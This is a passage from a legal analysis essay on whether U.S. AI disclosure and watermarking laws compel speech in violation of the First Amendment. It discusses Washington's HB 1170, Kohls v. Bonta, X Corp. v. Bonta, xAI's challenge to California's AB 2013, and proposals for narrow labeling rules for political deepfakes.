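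For files that carry no mark, the point probably still holds in 2026. Detection then means guessing from traces that the software leaves behind, and new models may leave different ones. The sponsors of the U.S. Senate bill left it to a working group to set criteria for accuracy and to decide "what widely available tools, if any, meet the criteria", so they did not assume that good tools exist.

Under a law like HB 1170, the company knows what mark it put in the file, so its software can look for that mark without having to judge whether the picture seems artificial. A mark is good evidence that AI was involved, but its absence proves very little. Witnesses in Washington said that people can remove watermarks and that no reliable method exists for making them permanent across different kinds of content. This is a serious objection to relying on the law to catch forgers, but it does not mean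 that honest users will face false accusations. Forged marks are a bigger risk for them. For example, a politician's aide could add one to a genuine, embarrassing photo and then dismiss the photo as fake. The Senate bill would prohibit this and require platforms to make an effort to counter false claims that real content is AI-generated.

Cohn's point about lawsuits does not apply to HB 1170. Only the state attorney general can enforce that bill, and only AI companies have to comply, so a candidate could not use it to sue a critic. The point applies much better to HB 366, which put the duty on the person paying for the ad and would have given rivals a reason to report each other.

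### Does a hidden mark burden the speaker?

In its 2025 article, FIRE treats compelled speech as a threat to people's control over their own expression, whether the government requires an opinion, a fact "or even just metadata". In *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), FIRE adds that mandatory labels and statements turn developers and users into "government mouthpieces for views they may not hold".

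The best reply is that a hidden mark has few of the effects that make compelled speech harmful. Unlike a spoken disclaimer, a line of metadata takes no airtime and leaves the campaign's message unchanged. If it doesn't identify the user, it gives an anonymous critic little reason to stay silent. It also states a fact about a company's product, such as "System X made this file on March 3," rather than a view. FIRE's article accepts that the government may require some facts of that kind, such as the country of origin on meat. On this argument, courts should review Washington's law under the *Zauderer* test or something close to it.

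FIRE would say that marking a picture differs from labeling a cut of meat, because people use image generators to express themselves and the mark goes into what they made. Cohn's work at FIRE supports this view. On the podcast, he discussed a brief he had written in a lawsuit over a chatbot, in which he argued that AI output is speech. The judge had not been prepared to hold that. If a company's AI output is the company's own speech, requiring a mark in it looks less like a rule about product labels and more like making a publisher add a line to every page.

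The reply still seems stronger for a mark that stays hidden, because the burden on the person using the software is so small. It gets weaker once someone else has to reveal the mark. Washington's law doesn't require platforms to do anything with the data, so a campaign's video could reach voters looking as the campaign intended. Under the Senate bill, a large platform that displayed the same video would have to tell viewers it was AI-generated, so the hidden mark would trigger the kind of visible disclaimer Cohn objects to.

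## Do the courts agree that AI disclosure laws compel speech unlawfully?

Courts have agreed in some cases but not others. One federal judge rejected California's required disclaimer for AI satire as compelled speech, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, blocked mandatory reports on content moderation. But another federal judge let California require AI companies to describe their training data. None of these cases concerned a short "made with AI" notice on an ordinary campaign ad, so we can only predict how courts would treat such a notice from the judges' reasoning.

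### *Kohls v. Bonta*

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". The title included the word "PARODY". Elon Musk shared the video in a post that drew over 100 million views, and Governor Gavin Newsom said that manipulating a voice this way should be illegal. Newsom signed AB 2839 that September. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

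AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly and maliciously distributing altered election content that looked authentic and was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. For content about candidates, the ban covered the 120 days before an election. Anyone who received the content could sue. Satirists could post it if they added a disclaimer saying it was manipulated. In a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text.

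Those letters would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. In *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that the disclaimer would drown out the joke and would fail even under the more lenient tests for commercial and election disclosures. However, Judge John Mendez wrote that narrowly tailored labels "could pass constitutional muster", and he left in force a requirement that audio recordings include a spoken disclosure at the start, at the end and every two minutes.

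California then asked the judge to strike the size rule and keep the disclaimer. He refused in August 2025 because, with the ban gone, the state would have required labels on jokes but not on serious forgeries (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025). He rejected the audio rule for a similar reason, because it applied only to candidates' depictions of themselves. He also wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke".

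Some of this reasoning applies only to comedy. But Mendez also held that strict scrutiny applies to any law that compels noncommercial speech, even a pure transparency measure. On that view, a required label on a candidate's ordinary attack ad would face strict scrutiny too. That standard is more favorable to Cohn's position than the exacting scrutiny he applied to S. 1596 in his testimony.

It is also the part of the ruling most open to challenge. The Supreme Court applied exacting scrutiny to sponsor disclaimers in *Citizens United*, and Mendez's first order cited a Ninth Circuit election case, *Smith v. Helzer* (2024), for the standard on political disclosures. Another judge could agree with him about satire and still treat an AI notice on a campaign ad as an election disclosure. District court rulings don't bind other judges, and this injunction protects only Kohls, the satire site The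 Babylon Bee and their fellow plaintiff, Kelly Chang Rickert.

California appealed in September 2025. In their March 2026 answer, the plaintiffs defend Mendez's ruling that Section 230, a federal statute, overrides a companion law, AB 2655, which requires large platforms to remove deceptive election content. Cohn wrote a supporting brief in that appeal, FIRE and TechFreedom's *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). It challenges the removal requirement rather than labels, and cites neither *Zauderer* nor *NIFLA*.

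Cohn and Mendez disagree about the danger of political deepfakes. Mendez found that California had a compelling interest in regulating them, citing expert evidence and the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary. AB 2839 failed because the state had not shown that fact-checking, counterspeech and existing law would be inadequate. Cohn says in his brief that no evidence suggests deepfakes have meaningfully affected American elections, and he questions whether protecting voters from false campaign speech is even a legitimate interest. If other courts follow Mendez on this point, states will meet the first requirement of strict scrutiny, and the dispute will be over whether their laws are narrowly tailored.

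### *X Corp. v. Bonta*

California's AB 587 required social media companies to report how they moderated particular kinds of content, including hate speech, misinformation and radicalization. The trial judge allowed it under *Zauderer*. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that the reports were not commercial speech and applying strict scrutiny.

The court objected mainly to the state's categories. Requiring platforms to describe their practices in those terms would have made them reveal their opinions on whether and how to moderate politically disputed content. As Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California in the xAI case, points out, the court accepted that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies might be commercial speech. A company can therefore have a weaker claim against having to publish its existing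 rules than against having to describe them in the state's terms.

The decision remains an important precedent. Mendez relied on it in 2025, and xAI has used it in its own appeal.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

AB 2013 requires developers that offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected it. Elon Musk's xAI asked a federal court to block the law, and Judge Jesus Bernal declined on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning.

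Bernal concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. Someone with a medical question, for example, might check whether a model's developer used medical data. xAI argued that California was really trying to influence its models' output by targeting biased data. Bernal replied that the language about bias came from a group supporting the bill and that nothing in the law itself suggested that aim.

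He chose intermediate scrutiny over the *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, though he was inclined to think the disclosures factual and uncontroversial. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but not a likelihood. Further evidence might show that the summaries do little to help consumers or that the law requires more than necessary.

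His reluctance to use *Zauderer* is hard to reconcile with Ninth Circuit precedent. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cite *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), a case about cellphone radiation warnings, where the court held that the test applies even when a disclosure does not correct a deception. The Ninth Circuit could therefore uphold his result under a more lenient test. It could also side with xAI, which argues that the summaries are not commercial speech.

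The court heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The law remains in force. That month, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

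### Is "made with AI" a plain fact?

*Zauderer* covers required statements that are factual and uncontroversial, but only in commercial speech. Whether it applies therefore depends on who has to make the statement as well as what it says.

*Zauderer* doesn't apply to a "Made with AI" notice on a candidate's ad, even if the notice is true, because a candidate asking for votes is not selling anything. *NIFLA*'s limits on the *Zauderer* test are therefore irrelevant here. The notice doesn't get more lenient treatment for being factual, either. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected a requirement that professional fundraisers tell donors what share of the money they collected had gone to charity.

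A court would therefore apply either strict or exacting scrutiny to a required notice on a candidate's ad. Requiring a notice on every ad that used AI would probably fail either test, since the rule would cover even the kitchen ad. Requiring a short notice on the fabricated hospital promise would have a good chance of surviving exacting scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the state would also have to show that a denial by the candidate or a fact-checker would not be enough.

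**A company advertising a product** has a much weaker objection. If a clothing shop shows a coat on an AI-generated model, the label describes the shop's own ad, unlike the notice in *NIFLA*, which was about state services. In *CTIA*, the Ninth Circuit asked whether a retailer had to take sides in a heated political controversy, so the fact that people argue about AI, as they do about abortion, doesn't by itself make the label controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that later rulings were stricter and rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk, but the shop can say whether it used AI without settling a scientific dispute.

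*NIFLA* therefore probably leaves this notice within *Zauderer*. The bigger danger is that a true notice could mislead. If the shop photographs a real coat on a real person and uses AI only to brighten the sky, "made with AI" may make shoppers think the coat is fake. The Ninth Circuit treats a statement that is literally true but misleading as not factual under *Zauderer*. FIRE warned that AI notices on political ads would themselves deceive people, an argument that could help a shop more than a candidate. Legislators could avoid this problem by requiring the notice only when AI generated the product or the person wearing it.

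A shop could also object to an accurate notice for being too large, because the Ninth Circuit rejected a San Francisco warning that would have taken up 20% of an advertisement.

Cohn's testimony does not address product ads. His complaint that an AI notice reveals only how an ad was made would presumably still apply to a notice about the brightened sky. It would be much weaker against a notice about the model wearing the coat, because shoppers use the picture to judge the fit.

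If an AI developer has to put a hidden mark in its output, such as "System X made this file on March 3," the mark states a fact about the developer's product and does not require an opinion. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compare training-data summaries to ingredient labels, and the comparison works about as well for such a mark. They add that xAI itself compared training data to ingredients when it argued that the information was a trade secret. Not all free speech groups share FIRE's suspicion of these laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also supports California in the xAI case, and its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

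Unlike the summaries, which sit on the company's website, the mark goes into a picture that a customer may have made to attack the governor. Cohn has argued that AI output is speech, so he would probably say that this mark belongs with compelled political speech and not with ingredient lists. A court could answer that the mark describes the tool and doesn't change the picture's message. That seems right for a hidden mark, but a visible label across the picture would be much harder to defend this way.

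*X Corp.* suggests a further difficulty for laws that cover only deceptive content. The federal AI Labeling Act of 2026 would apply only when a reasonable person would believe that AI had not generated the content. If the developer makes that judgment, the label is no longer a simple record of what the software did. Deciding whether a picture looks real is far less political than giving an opinion on how to moderate hate speech, so this probably would not invalidate the law. Still, requiring a hidden mark on every file would avoid the judgment, and would burden users little because nobody sees it. A narrow rule is safer for visible labels on political ads.

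### The best case for a narrow law

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, supported the FCC's proposal but wanted a different test for when ads need a notice. The Brennan Center (2024) agreed with critics that a notice on every ad with any AI content would become meaningless. It proposed requiring one only if a reasonable viewer would come away with "a substantially different understanding" of the speech or events than what took place. Its test would also have covered fakes made with ordinary editing software.

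This version deals with two of Cohn's objections. The kitchen ad would need no notice, and the false hospital promise would need one whether the opponent used AI or spliced real footage. But covering ordinary editing raises an old argument about campaign ads, because campaigns cut speeches all the time and stations or regulators would have to decide which cuts changed the meaning. Cohn would probably say, as he did about the proposed federal ban, that rivals would exploit that uncertainty to challenge ads they disliked.

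**Voters' interest in knowing what is real.** The Brennan Center argues that the government has a compelling interest in an informed electorate and that disclosure leaves campaigns free to use AI. One of its examples is a 2023 television ad in which a group supporting Ron DeSantis used a clone of Donald Trump's voice. A viewer who thinks Trump is speaking is mistaken about a basic fact, and a notice could correct that mistake immediately.

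Cohn's reasoning suggests two replies. In FIRE and TechFreedom's brief, he calls the government's interest in protecting voters from falsehood paternalistic, because it assumes they can't judge for themselves. This argument works better against a law that removes ads than one that labels them, since voters who see a labeled ad still decide for themselves, with one more fact. He could also demand evidence that labels help, which is a stronger argument. In the New York University experiment, labeling an attack ad did not improve ratings of the candidate it attacked.

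The Brennan Center also worries about the "liar's dividend", the advantage a politician gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake when voters know that convincing fakes exist. A label requirement would do little to prevent this, and by Cohn's logic it might even help the liar, who could claim that an opponent had illegally left off the label.

Cohn's brief gives an example that poses a problem even for a rule limited to deceptive depictions. In March 2026 Senate Republicans released a deepfake of James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, that attacked him with his own words. Cohn argues that California's law would require platforms to remove such a video even when it accurately repeated what a candidate had written.

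He would presumably object to labeling it too, especially with the Brennan Center's suggested notice that the message contains "information substantially manipulated" by AI or other technical means. Viewers might doubt words that Talarico really wrote. "Manipulated" also sounds like an accusation, so a campaign has more reason to object to it than to "made with AI". But the problem is mostly the wording. A notice that AI created the footage but the words came from the candidate's own writing would be more accurate and would hurt an honest ad less.

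The Brennan Center did not ask for a time limit, but limiting the rule to the days before an election would strengthen its case. In his brief, Cohn attacks California's 120-day period on the ground that counterspeech works better when a candidate has longer to reply. He cites *McIntyre*, where the Court distinguished leaflets handed out on the eve of an election from those distributed months earlier. The same reasoning helps a law with a much shorter period. If the hospital video appears on the Saturday before a Tuesday election, the candidate has three days to reach everyone who saw it.

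Cohn would probably still say three days is enough, since a rebuttal can go viral too. His brief adds that people already detect and refute political deepfakes quickly. The experts in *Kohls* disagreed. California's said deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread too fast for governments to counter, while the plaintiffs' said tools such as X's Community Notes, which let users add corrections to posts, could work at scale. Mendez decided the point against California, which had the burden of proof. A state that required a short notice in the last week of a campaign would have less to justify than California did with its ban.

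Legal scholar Robert Post, quoted by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argues that required commercial disclosures advance First Amendment values because they give the public accurate information and a seller's autonomy is not at stake. His argument helps the state against the shop and probably against the AI developer. It does not help much against a candidate, whose freedom to choose her own message is what Cohn wants to protect.

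On political speech, Mendez cited Eugene Volokh, who thinks narrow restrictions on lies about how an election works might be acceptable but that speakers should be immune from liability for lies about candidates. A label law limited to false voting dates or polling places would therefore be relatively safe, but it would add little, since Cohn already relies on existing law to punish those lies. The dispute is over fakes about candidates, and there Volokh's view favors Cohn. But Volokh was writing about liability for lying, whereas a campaign that complied with a label law could still run its ad.
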